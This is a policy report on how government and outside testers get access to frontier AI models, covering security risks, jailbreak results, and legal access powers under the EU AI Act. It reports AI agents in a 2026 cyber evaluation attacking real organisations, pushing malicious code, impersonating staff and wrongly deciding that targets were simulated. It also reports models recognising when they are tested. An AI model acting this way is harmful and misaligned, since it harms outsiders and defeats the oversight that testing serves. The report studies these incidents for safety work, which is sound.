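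## Security risks of giving testers such models

In the last example, $50,000 of training nearly doubled a model's score on dangerous cyber tasks. The reviewer learned something useful, but a more dangerous model now exists, along with the data that made it more dangerous. Developers worry about who else might get hold of the model or the data.

Nobody needs a jailbreak to misuse a helpful-only model. A dishonest employee of the tester, or someone who stole an employee's password, could ask it for help with a weapon and get the best answer it can give. A checkpoint saved before refusal training carries much the same risk.

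Fine-tuning creates further risks. The training data may include complete solutions for carrying out cyberattacks or steps in weapons work, which an attacker could use even without the model. A thief could also learn from the results how much training a stolen model needs, and on what. After OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible, both the trained weights and the method for producing them would have been worth stealing.

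Developers also have trade secrets to protect. A tester who fine-tunes a model and watches how it responds might learn something about its design.

### How a RUSI taskforce rated the risks

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates the risks of different kinds of access to closed models. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published it in May. The report draws on three workshops and other consultations with 39 experts, some of them from frontier AI companies.

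Google, which has an interest in the answer, helped pay for the project, although the report favours secure access over blanket restrictions. The report covers evaluation companies and independent researchers but not government regulators. A government tester can use its categories, but the ratings may not carry over, because a government body may have security-cleared staff and secure buildings but is also an attractive target for foreign spies.

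The report has seven risk categories and treats an eighth, weaponisation, as a possible outcome of the others. These are its ratings for three kinds of access:

| Risk | What it means | Sending prompts | Fine-tuning and other changes to the model | Reading the model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Copying the weights, or training an imitation on the model's outputs | Medium | Medium | High |
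| Capability reconstruction | Learning enough about how the model was made to build a similar one | Low | N/A | Medium |
| Model manipulation | Altering the model so that it behaves differently | N/A | High | N/A |
| Jailbreak | Getting round the safeguards | High | High | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Leaking sensitive material by mistake | Low | Medium | High |
| Credential compromise | Stealing a tester's login | Medium | Medium | Medium |
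| Access persistence | Using a login that still works after the review | Medium | High | N/A |
| Weaponisation | Using the model to do real harm | Medium | High | Medium |

"High" means that the access is a main route to the harm, and that causing the harm would be significantly harder without it. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and say that some of the threats are hypothetical.

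They consider changing a model the riskiest kind of access, but that category also covers direct edits to the weights and safety controls, which give a tester far more power than fine-tuning through an interface. Manipulation worries them because the change lasts and affects everyone who uses the model afterwards. This risk mostly disappears if the tester trains a separate copy that the developer never serves to customers. The weaponisation risk remains, because the copy may be more dangerous than the original.

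The ratings give little support to the worry about trade secrets. The report marks capability reconstruction as not applicable to fine-tuning, but rates it a medium risk when testers can read a model's internals and a high risk when they can see its training data. The worry is therefore a better reason to restrict those two kinds of access.

The report doesn't rate helpful-only models or checkpoints separately. The closest category it does rate is sending prompts, which it rates medium for weaponisation. The rating for a helpful-only model should probably be higher, because the user would have no refusals to overcome.

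In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. The leak is a strong argument against giving testers the weights, but they can query a helpful-only model, or fine-tune a model, through an interface without receiving them.

### AISI's incident in July 2026

Hurel and colleagues mainly consider people who abuse their access or make mistakes. They name misbehaviour by the model itself as another source of risk but largely set it aside. Two months after they published, misbehaviour by a model caused a serious incident at AISI.

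AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber evaluation in which seven models made 122 attempts at a challenge on simulated networks. In 10 of those attempts, the models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, which included trying to push malicious code into a public software project. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single attempt.

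That is 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These figures don't give a reliable rate for either model. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used things it had left online.

AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the agents open internet access to measure what a capable attacker could do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the safeguards the company normally deploys with released models such as Fable 5 were off. AISI's report doesn't mention removing refusal training, so Mythos 5 presumably kept it. The incident is therefore weak evidence about the particular dangers of helpful-only models, but it does show that testers can't rely on a model's remaining safety training to contain it.

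AISI's security team discovered the problem on 28 July, when its general monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, and no monitoring covered the evaluation itself. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions. A human maintainer had rejected the malicious code, and AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

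The test itself contributed to the agents' misbehavior. In a number of runs, faulty instructions made the challenge look unsolvable within the intended limits. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. But in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed.

Better instructions might not have been enough. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

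AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that it had since made three changes with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre:

- It tightened its controls on internet access, which is no longer standard in its cyber tests.
- It introduced monitoring that watches evaluations as they run.
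- It reassessed the design of its evaluations and test environments.

AISI could then resume most of its evaluation work, though it described the changes as a first phase. Later that month, AISI (2026) said the changes were based on the principle that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

Private testers have had similar failures. In September, Anthropic assessed four incidents, three of which it had already described in July. All four came from tests built by the same outside partner, in which Claude was told it had no internet access. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

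In another case, described in Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the testing company made up a company name for an exercise, and the name matched a real internet domain. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that in October 2026, agents in a third-party evaluation probed its website and impersonated its staff but did not reach private data. Developers and their contractors run these tests anyway, so keeping models from government testers would remove only part of the risk.

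### Safeguards and what they cost the tester

The most useful protection against theft is to keep the weights on the developer's computers. For fine-tuning, the tester uploads training examples through an interface, the developer's machines train a separate copy, and the tester sends prompts to that copy. AISI's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, already listed secure fine-tuning methods among the tools the institute might develop. Hurel and colleagues recommend sandboxed fine-tuning but also suggest restricting access to the components used for reinforcement learning from human feedback. A broad version of that restriction could prevent some of the strongest capability tests.

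Somebody can still misuse the trained copy through the interface even if the weights stay in one place. Background checks on staff, accounts that expire automatically and logs of who did what all reduce that risk. The developer can also delete the copy once the tester no longer needs to rerun anything. An expiry date should follow the agreed end of the review, so that a delay in setting up the tests doesn't use up the testing time.

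An isolated environment limits what the model can do to outsiders. The Australian government's November 2026 guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, covers cyber tests with reduced or disabled safeguards. It advises testers to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, to give it few permissions and short-lived credentials, and to practise shutting the test down. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

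Isolation can lower a model's score. AISI had allowed internet access partly so that agents could download the tools they needed, as a real attacker would. A tester can put copies of common tools and reference pages inside the isolated network, but the model may still fail a task because something is missing. Such failures are part of the elicitation gap, and the reviewer should check the transcripts for them before concluding from a low score that the model lacks the capability.

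### When the developer can read the test questions

Some of RUSI's proposed controls would let the developer see what a tester is asking. RUSI recommends logging and reviewing sessions to prevent model theft, and having the developer review query patterns to prevent capability reconstruction. These are sensible precautions against copying, but a capability test can look much like copying because both involve thousands of systematic questions. The developer may therefore want to read the questions to tell testing from copying.

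A developer that sees a reviewer's secret questions can undermine the test. In an invented example, a model solves 60 of 200 secret tasks, or 30%. The developer sees the tasks and trains the next version to fail or refuse 20 of those the model had solved. The score drops to 20%, although the model would still solve 30% of similar tasks that the developer hasn't seen. This could happen without any intent to cheat, since logged questions could end up in training data by accident.

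Test questions may also be secret because a government based them on classified knowledge of how attackers work. Merely asking about a method could reveal that the government knows of it. Fine-tuning increases this risk because the tester has to upload worked solutions as well as questions.

A tester and a developer could divide the logs. The developer would record which account was active, when, and how much computing it used. The tester would keep the prompts and answers, and would agree to share the relevant ones after a security incident. The developer could then spot an account in use at odd hours without seeing the content of the test. The tester would have to monitor for misuse itself, because the developer's automatic checks couldn't read the content either. This monitoring would matter even more in the EU, where the Commission has the power to have logging disabled.

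The "confidential inference systems" that Hurel and colleagues list as a protection against model theft may also help. These run a model inside sealed hardware whose contents the machine's operator can't read, so a suitable design could also hide the tester's prompts from the developer. The developer could instead install the model on government computers. That would keep the prompts private but create a second place from which someone could steal the weights, so it is probably worth doing only for classified tests that the reviewer can't run any other way.

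A tester can fine-tune a model while exposing only a few secret tasks to the developer, because a few worked solutions are often enough to bring out a hidden ability. A reviewer with 200 secret tasks, for example, could train the model on a few of the least sensitive, treat those as known to the developer from then on, and keep the rest for scoring.

The RUSI report suggests requiring testers to tell the developer about dual-use capabilities within a set number of hours. Early warning is valuable if the company already uses the model internally. A government tester could immediately report the capability and how serious it is, but hold back the exact tasks until the review ends so that the developer can't train against them in the meantime.

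### Whether to give access, and how

Most of these objections concern how a developer should give access. The developer usually already has a helpful-only version for its own staff to test, so refusing a government request only avoids the extra exposure from one more group of users. If the weights stay where they are and the tester's accounts are few, closely monitored and temporary, that exposure should be small compared with the value of checking an inability argument for a model that millions of people may use.

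A developer has good reason to withhold access from a tester with poor security, but only until the tester fixes the problem. AISI applied this standard to itself when it paused its riskiest tests. A developer that refuses access on these grounds should say what the tester must change and hold its own staff and contractors to the same standard.

Heavy fine-tuning can create a dangerous model that nobody had before, so the test is worth running only if its result could change the decision. If a helpful-only version has already crossed the danger threshold, training it further adds risk without helping the reviewer decide whether the inability argument holds. If it is just below the threshold and the developer plans to publish the weights, the reviewer badly needs the result, because other people will be able to do the same training after release.

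## What government testers have received since 2023

In October 2024, after about a year of testing, the AI Security Institute asked developers for helpful-only versions of their models, safeguards that could be switched on and off, and fine-tuning through an API. It also wanted the results of the company's own tests and regular discussions with the staff who knew most about testing the model. It suggested that developers promise not to log its questions. It did not ask for a series of checkpoints.

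The time AISI needed to test a model depended on what it found. It planned to start with automated tests, which take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If a result was surprising, it would spend another one or two weeks on tests with more manual work. If those results were also worrying, expert red teaming and trials with human participants could take several more weeks, bringing the total to more than a month. To save time before a release, AISI was considering doing most of the work on an earlier "proxy" model, but it hadn't decided how similar the proxy would have to be to the released model.

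Since 2023, developers have at least sometimes given government testers helpful-only versions of their models and switched off safeguards. Published accounts are much less clear about whether developers have allowed fine-tuning.

### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

UK AISI had begun testing models before release by February 2024, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. In April it agreed with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, to test models jointly and share access to them. The US institute made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that August, and NIST expected them to lead to both evaluations and exploratory research.

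Access may have varied between companies from the start. A critic argued in the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* that AISI had only shallow access to the model in June 2024, whereas Google DeepMind had let outside groups turn its safety filters down or off. This is an outsider's inference, so it is weak evidence of AISI's actual access.

Two joint technical reports from late 2024 are more informative. For the first, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October. They had access to a pre-release version for a "limited period" and warned that an updated version might give different results.

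At least one version the testers received still refused harmful requests, and their tests of its safeguards show how much refusals can hide a model's capabilities. UK AISI used AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents that it had helped to write, with simulated tools so that the agents couldn't do real damage. The model scored 5.8% without a jailbreak and 70.6% with a simple one that the testers had not tuned for it. It did the tasks it agreed to do about equally well in both cases, so the higher score came almost entirely from refusing less often.

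With a different jailbreak, the model complied with 77.8% of a set of harmful written questions on the first attempt, and with 97.8% in at least one of five attempts. Its accuracy on difficult science questions barely changed, falling from 60.6% to 60.1%. A tester who used this jailbreak instead of a helpful-only version would therefore lose little of the model's ability, but would get no useful answer to about a fifth of such harmful questions on the first attempt.

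The report includes no tests on biological weapons, where refusals would have mattered most. US AISI used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research and noted that the questions did not cover clearly risky activities. UK AISI chose not to publish its biology findings.

The cyber results are more informative about what the model could not do. UK AISI set 47 capture-the-flag challenges and gave the model ten attempts at each. The model solved 90% of the 29 tasks that experts had rated at technical non-expert level, and 5 (36%) of the 14 rated at cybersecurity apprentice level. If those 14 were a random sample of apprentice-level tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate would run from about 16% to 61%, which is too wide to support a firm claim that the model was below apprentice level.

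The testers also helped the model with some tasks it had failed. On one difficult challenge, it consistently found two of the three vulnerabilities, but even with further hints it could not complete the core of the attack. This is better evidence of inability than a failed automated run, because the testers had ruled out some simpler reasons for failure.

US AISI found that cutting the limit on a model's messages from 100 to 50 lowered its success rate on another set of challenges by less than 1%, so longer runs would probably have added little. This may not be true of newer models. In 2026, UK AISI and the testing company Irregular found that evaluators need large computing budgets to understand what recent models can do in cybersecurity.

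The two institutes reported other weaknesses in their elicitation. UK AISI tried only one agent design in its cyber tests, and fixing two faults in its setup raised the scores. Both institutes spent much less on each task than it would have cost to hire a person to do it. They expected users to find ways to get better performance from the model and to bypass its safeguards more thoroughly.

In December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a similar report on OpenAI's o1. They again had access for a limited period, this time to an early version without the full set of safeguards planned for the public model. This version made errors when using tools and formatting its output. Staff changed the prompts and added ways for the agent to recover, but problems remained after the first full run, so they made more changes and ran everything again.

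o1 solved 45% of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a public set from professional-level competitions, compared with 35% for the best of the other models. On UK AISI's challenges it solved 79% of the non-expert tasks, fewer than the 90% that the best comparison model solved, and it tied with the best at 46% on apprentice tasks. It's odd for a model to lead on the harder competition tasks and trail on the easier ones. The faults in tool use may have lowered its score, and the institutes acknowledged that a version better suited to tools might do better on many tests.

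The testers made no claims about other versions of o1. The version they tested had fewer safeguards than the released model, which made refusals less of a problem, but the tool faults could still have hidden some of its abilities. A developer therefore could not use these results alone to argue that the released model lacks an ability.

Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the o1 test runs and advised on how realistic the tasks were. A private tester would struggle to get similar help.

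### Models without guardrails in 2025

On 12 September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each described a year or more of work with the British and American institutes. These accounts show that government testers had received versions of models with safeguards removed.

Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it gave CAISI and AISI model versions ranging from "completely unprotected" to fully safeguarded. It also supplied helpful-only versions, which testers used to measure capabilities and to score harmful answers. Anthropic had therefore met two of the three requests AISI made in 2024.

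Most of the work Anthropic described was about safeguards. The institutes attacked several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters meant to block jailbreaks, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic gave them details of how the safeguards worked and let them see the filters' scores as they tested. One of the institutes' attacks encoded harmful conversations so effectively that Anthropic restructured the whole system instead of fixing only that flaw.

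According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), AISI started testing the company's protections against biological misuse in May 2025. It continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI says it gave AISI helpful-only versions "with certain guardrails removed". It also switched off selected safeguards, stopped banning the testers' accounts, and let them read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse.

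AISI used this access to look for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. By the end, finding a jailbreak that defeated the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded. This result helps support a control argument, but it is little evidence of what GPT-5 could do without its safeguards. OpenAI did not report that AISI used the helpful-only versions to measure capability.

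CAISI had been testing the capabilities of OpenAI's models in cybersecurity and in chemistry and biology for more than a year, but OpenAI didn't disclose which versions CAISI used. In a separate project, CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent and later attacked the released product. It found a way to take control of the agent's computer session that worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

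The institutes broadly confirmed this account. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, UK AISI thanked both companies for in-depth access that included non-public tools and details of safeguards. NIST (2025) attributed security improvements at both companies to research and evaluations that CAISI did with AISI.

Press coverage made the access sound broader than the companies' own posts did. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* described OpenAI's test models as stripped of any guardrails, but OpenAI had written only that it removed certain ones. CyberScoop also said the companies shared training data, which neither company's post mentions.

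UK AISI's sabotage tests later in 2025 covered Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and one pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, according to its report *Investigating models for misalignment*. In the fuller case study, Souly and colleagues had the complete written reasoning of the Anthropic models but not of GPT-5.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes outside testing before release, often with a very rapid turnaround. That could be enough time for AISI's automated tests, but it leaves little for the manual work AISI wanted to do after a surprising result.

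In the same card, Anthropic reports comparing an early post-training snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 with the final model. Internal patterns associated with fake or fictional content were stronger in the final model during alignment tests. AISI had found that the model wasn't especially good, compared with earlier models, at recognising tests when asked to. Anthropic concluded that the model may have been able to recognise tests from near the start of post-training, and that further training made it more inclined to notice them. AISI could not have seen that change from the final model alone.

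### Tests of the 2026 models

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. NIST, which announced the figure, also said that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards so that it can thoroughly test capabilities and risks related to national security.

This is the clearest official sign that such access has become common in the United States, but it omits how many of the 40 evaluations used these models and which developers supplied them. The 40 evaluations also appear to include tests done after release. "Reduced safeguards" could mean a helpful-only model, or an ordinary model with its filters off and its refusal training intact.

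CAISI's agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from other parts of government can take part. This should make the tests more realistic, because the testers can draw on secret knowledge of how attackers work. It also means some results will probably never become public.

In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release because of its cyber skills. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, but its testers may have started before the announcement.

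UK AISI found that Mythos Preview had improved on capture-the-flag challenges and significantly on multi-step attack simulations. A few weeks later, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of those simulations. Which version was tested matters more for the simulations the models failed than for these successes.

AISI also studied whether models would misbehave. In April, it described sabotage tests on pre-release snapshots of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. AISI switched off the developers' cyber filters for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for the July cyber evaluation that led to its security incident.

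OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore can't defend Astra's release by arguing that the model is unable to carry out cyberattacks.

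The British government said that AISI had tested Astra before its release. Later that month, AISI reported that in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models.

AISI has agreements with other developers too. It expanded its research partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it began working with Microsoft to evaluate high-risk capabilities and test safeguards.

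The New York Times article reports that AISI's researchers don't receive information about how the leading models are trained and created. This makes all these tests harder to interpret, because the researchers can't easily judge how far a snapshot's results apply to the released model.

### Britain loses access for several weeks

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI for testing. This was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that similar American organisations did get access. IT Pro could not confirm why AISI was left out.

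The problem then affected OpenAI too. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to withhold these models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

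If that is right, the policy may also explain what happened with Mythos 5.1, although the reported request concerned the later models. Under the policy, AISI could still have tested Astra before release if American testers had finished in time. But a request to wait can amount to a refusal in practice, because AISI has no time to run even its quickest tests if the American review ends the day before launch.

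The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US government had reversed its position and that developers could again share models with AISI before release. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), adds that representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. AISI's December study of how models respond to monitoring and tests supports the report, because it used a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched in November.

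The dispute lasted only about six weeks, but several major models came out in that time. It showed that AISI can lose access for reasons unrelated to its security or competence, even when a developer has cooperated with it for years.

### Access by model

The table lists the main tests in order. "Unclear" means AISI's short summaries and the press reports don't give the detail, although AISI's full results may.

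| Tester | Model | Version supplied | Safeguards removed? | Fine-tuning allowed? | Time given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US institutes, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Pre-release | Not disclosed; at least one version refused harmful requests | None described in the methods | "Limited period" |
| UK and US institutes, 2024 | o1 | Early pre-release version with faults in tool use | Some were missing | None described in the general methods | "Limited period" |
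| AISI and CAISI, 2025 | Claude models, including Opus 4 and 4.1 | Several, including helpful-only | Yes, in some versions | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; work was continuous |
| AISI, 2025 | ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Included helpful-only versions | Yes, some of them | Not disclosed | May to August, for tests of safeguards |
| CAISI, 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | Early access, then the released product | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
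| AISI, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pre-release access | Unclear | Unclear | Often a very rapid turnaround |
| AISI, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | One pre-release snapshot | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| CAISI, by May 2026 | Models in more than 40 evaluations | Released and unreleased | "Frequently" | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| AISI, April–May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Pre-release snapshot, and a newer checkpoint in May | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
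| AISI, spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| AISI, July 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Unclear | Cyber filters off | Unclear | Unclear |
| AISI, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Tested before release | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| AISI, September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | None before release | – | – | None before release |
| AISI, late 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Pre-release | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

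### Fine-tuning and checkpoints

Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts from 2025 are the most detailed public lists of what government testers have received, and neither includes fine-tuning. Anthropic listed helpful-only versions, safeguard prototypes, internal documents and filter scores. OpenAI's list was similar. NIST's May 2026 statement about reduced safeguards doesn't mention fine-tuning either. In their 2024 reports, the two institutes described improving the models' performance with better prompts, tools and agent software, but not with further training.

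Government testers may still have fine-tuned a closed frontier model. In October 2024, the AI Security Institute (AISI) listed fine-tuning among the methods it was already using to bring out capabilities, but didn't name the models. It could have used models with public weights, or the fine-tuning services that some companies sell. The Star reports that AISI keeps much of its research private and shares some of it only with certain companies and government agencies.

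UK AISI has clearly used fine-tuning on models whose weights its researchers could use, including the Llama models in its sandbagging contest. Testers need nobody's permission to fine-tune open-weight models. In 2026, AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A government can therefore practise its methods on fairly strong models while it negotiates for access to closed ones, but the results won't show how a particular closed model would respond to the same training.

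There is slightly more evidence about checkpoints. AISI tested at least two versions of Mythos Preview, but the newer checkpoint came after the model's launch, so these tests did not cover a series of checkpoints from the training that led to the release.

Anthropic said government testers had access "at various stages of model development." This could mean a longer series, or it could mean early and late versions of different products, since the examples that followed were mostly about successive versions of the filters. OpenAI described a similar cycle in which AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI tried again. Such testing shows how the safeguards improved, but a reviewer can't use it to find out when a dangerous capability appeared in the underlying model.

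AISI and CAISI could clear up most of this without revealing dangerous details by stating, for each result they publish, which version of the model they tested, which safeguards were off, whether they fine-tuned the model, and how many working days they had.

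## What the law lets a regulator demand

AISI and CAISI depend on voluntary agreements, so a developer that declines to give either body a helpful-only version breaks no law. In the EU, a developer that refuses a formal request for access risks a fine of up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026.

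### Article 92 and its implementing regulation

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the information the Office has already gathered is not enough. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks that the most capable models pose, for example to public health or security. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives.

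According to the text on the European Commission's website, the Commission can request access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must state the reasons, a deadline and the possible fines. Before making a request, the AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

Article 92 doesn't mention weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) does, and it is much more specific. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Its Article 2 lists these kinds of access:

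| Access the Commission may request | Example of its use in a capability review |
|---|---|
| APIs | Setting the model test tasks |
| Internal access | Using the interfaces that the developer's staff use |
| Source code | Checking which filters and instructions surround the model |
| Model weights | Running the model without the developer's filters |
| The infrastructure that hosts the model | Confirming that the version under test is the one customers get |
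| Inspecting and modifying the system state during an interaction | Watching or changing the model's internal activations while it works |

The list is open-ended. Access may include everything the developer's own employees have, and more. The developer must also ensure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes an appropriate evaluation. A low cap on questions or an automatic ban on accounts that ask about weapons would probably count as such a constraint.

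The Commission can also make the developer disable any logging that could track the Commission's access, to the extent needed to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. Disabling it would protect secret test questions.

All of this access must suit the evaluation's objectives, and the Commission's decision must specify the technical means, components and conditions. A reviewer who wants a helpful-only version, four checkpoints and a month of computing time should therefore name each one and explain why the evaluation needs it. A vague request would allow the developer to supply less. The developer can also ask for more time if it gives reasons.

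The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It must check the expert's security and consider any contracts between the expert and the developer over at least the previous 12 months. Reviewing contracts protects independence, but it could count against some of the people who know most about testing unreleased models, because developers have recently hired them.

Neither text requires a developer to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model. In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, but it needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. An unconvincing inability argument might not be enough evidence.

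Neither the Commission nor a court appears to have ruled on how these provisions apply to checkpoints, helpful-only models or fine-tuning, so the answers below are interpretations of the text.

### Does "the model" include earlier checkpoints?

The main obstacle to demanding a checkpoint is the Act's definition of "general-purpose AI model". In SpringLex, an unofficial online copy of the Act, the definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A checkpoint that no customer has used seems to fall under this exclusion. If each checkpoint is a separate model, the Commission can't demand one like this under Article 92.

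A regulator could argue that checkpoints are part of the released model's history. The regulation gives the Commission access to "all the elements" of a model that the evaluation needs, and some of the developer's employees can presumably load old checkpoints. The Commission would use the checkpoint to learn about the released model, such as why its score on dangerous tasks suddenly fell. This seems to be the better reading of the regulation for a model already on the market, as long as the Commission can show why it needs the checkpoint.

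The argument is weaker while a model is still in training. Stan reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but neither Article 92 nor the regulation expressly gives it that power. The interim measures partly support Stan's reading, because a power to keep a model off the market suggests the Commission can sometimes act before release.

A current dispute may help to settle whether the Commission can demand a checkpoint from a model that isn't yet on the market. The Commission has been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that broke into outside organisations during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. Lawyers argue that the research exemption excludes testing from the Act, as Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human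 direction’* (2026). The dispute is about harm during a test, not a request for checkpoints, but if the lawyers are right, the Commission would find it harder to make such a request binding.

Even on the wider reading, the Commission can get only checkpoints that still exist, and neither text requires developers to keep them. A reviewer who might need them should ask the developer early on to save them.

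### Must a developer make a helpful-only version?

A regulator probably cannot demand a version of a model that nobody has trained. Article 92 and the regulation give access to a model, and a version that does not exist yet is hardly an element of it.

The Commission could argue that refusals are a constraint that impedes the evaluation. This argument works better for filters and account bans, which sit outside the weights, than for refusals trained into the weights, which are part of how the model behaves rather than a limit on the Commission's access to it. A court might still accept that refusing every question about pathogens impedes a biology test as much as a filter would. The developer would then have to do some training to comply.

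This question matters less for Anthropic and OpenAI, which already make helpful-only versions. As with checkpoints, a developer could argue that these are research models that were never on the market. But a helpful-only version of a released model is closer to the product than an early checkpoint is, and if employees use it to test the product, the regulation's reference to employees' access gives the Commission a good claim to it.

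### Does access to weights include a right to fine-tune them?

The regulation doesn't mention fine-tuning, but it does mention modifying the system state "during interaction with the model", without defining that state. The phrase most naturally describes temporary changes, such as altering the model's activations partway through a task. Fine-tuning makes a lasting change to the weights, so a developer could argue that the Commission's wording doesn't cover it.

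However, the list is open-ended, and some of the developer's employees fine-tune models as part of their job. Refusing to allow fine-tuning could also materially impede an evaluation, because a few training examples can reveal an ability that prompting misses. The text therefore probably allows fine-tuning if the Commission's decision asks for it and explains the need. The Commission's case would be stronger if it trained a separate copy that no customer would use.

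The Commission also needs computing power to make use of its access. The decision can set minimum requirements for the access, including for latency (how long the model takes to respond) and throughput (how much it can process at once). These requirements are better suited to running a model than to training it. The regulation also refers to the infrastructure that hosts the model, which may not be where the developer trains it. If the developer won't lend its training computers, the Commission would have to move the weights to its own computers, which would add a risk of theft.

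### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission has started with written questions and does not appear to have used Article 92 yet. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers of the most capable models got extra questions about their duties on systemic risk.

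Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that one subject of the EU's requests to AI developers was how much access they give to outside evaluators. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that a company that ignores a request can get a second one, and then a fine if it still doesn't answer.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gained access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). The arrangement looks voluntary. Brussels had been negotiating for the model, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

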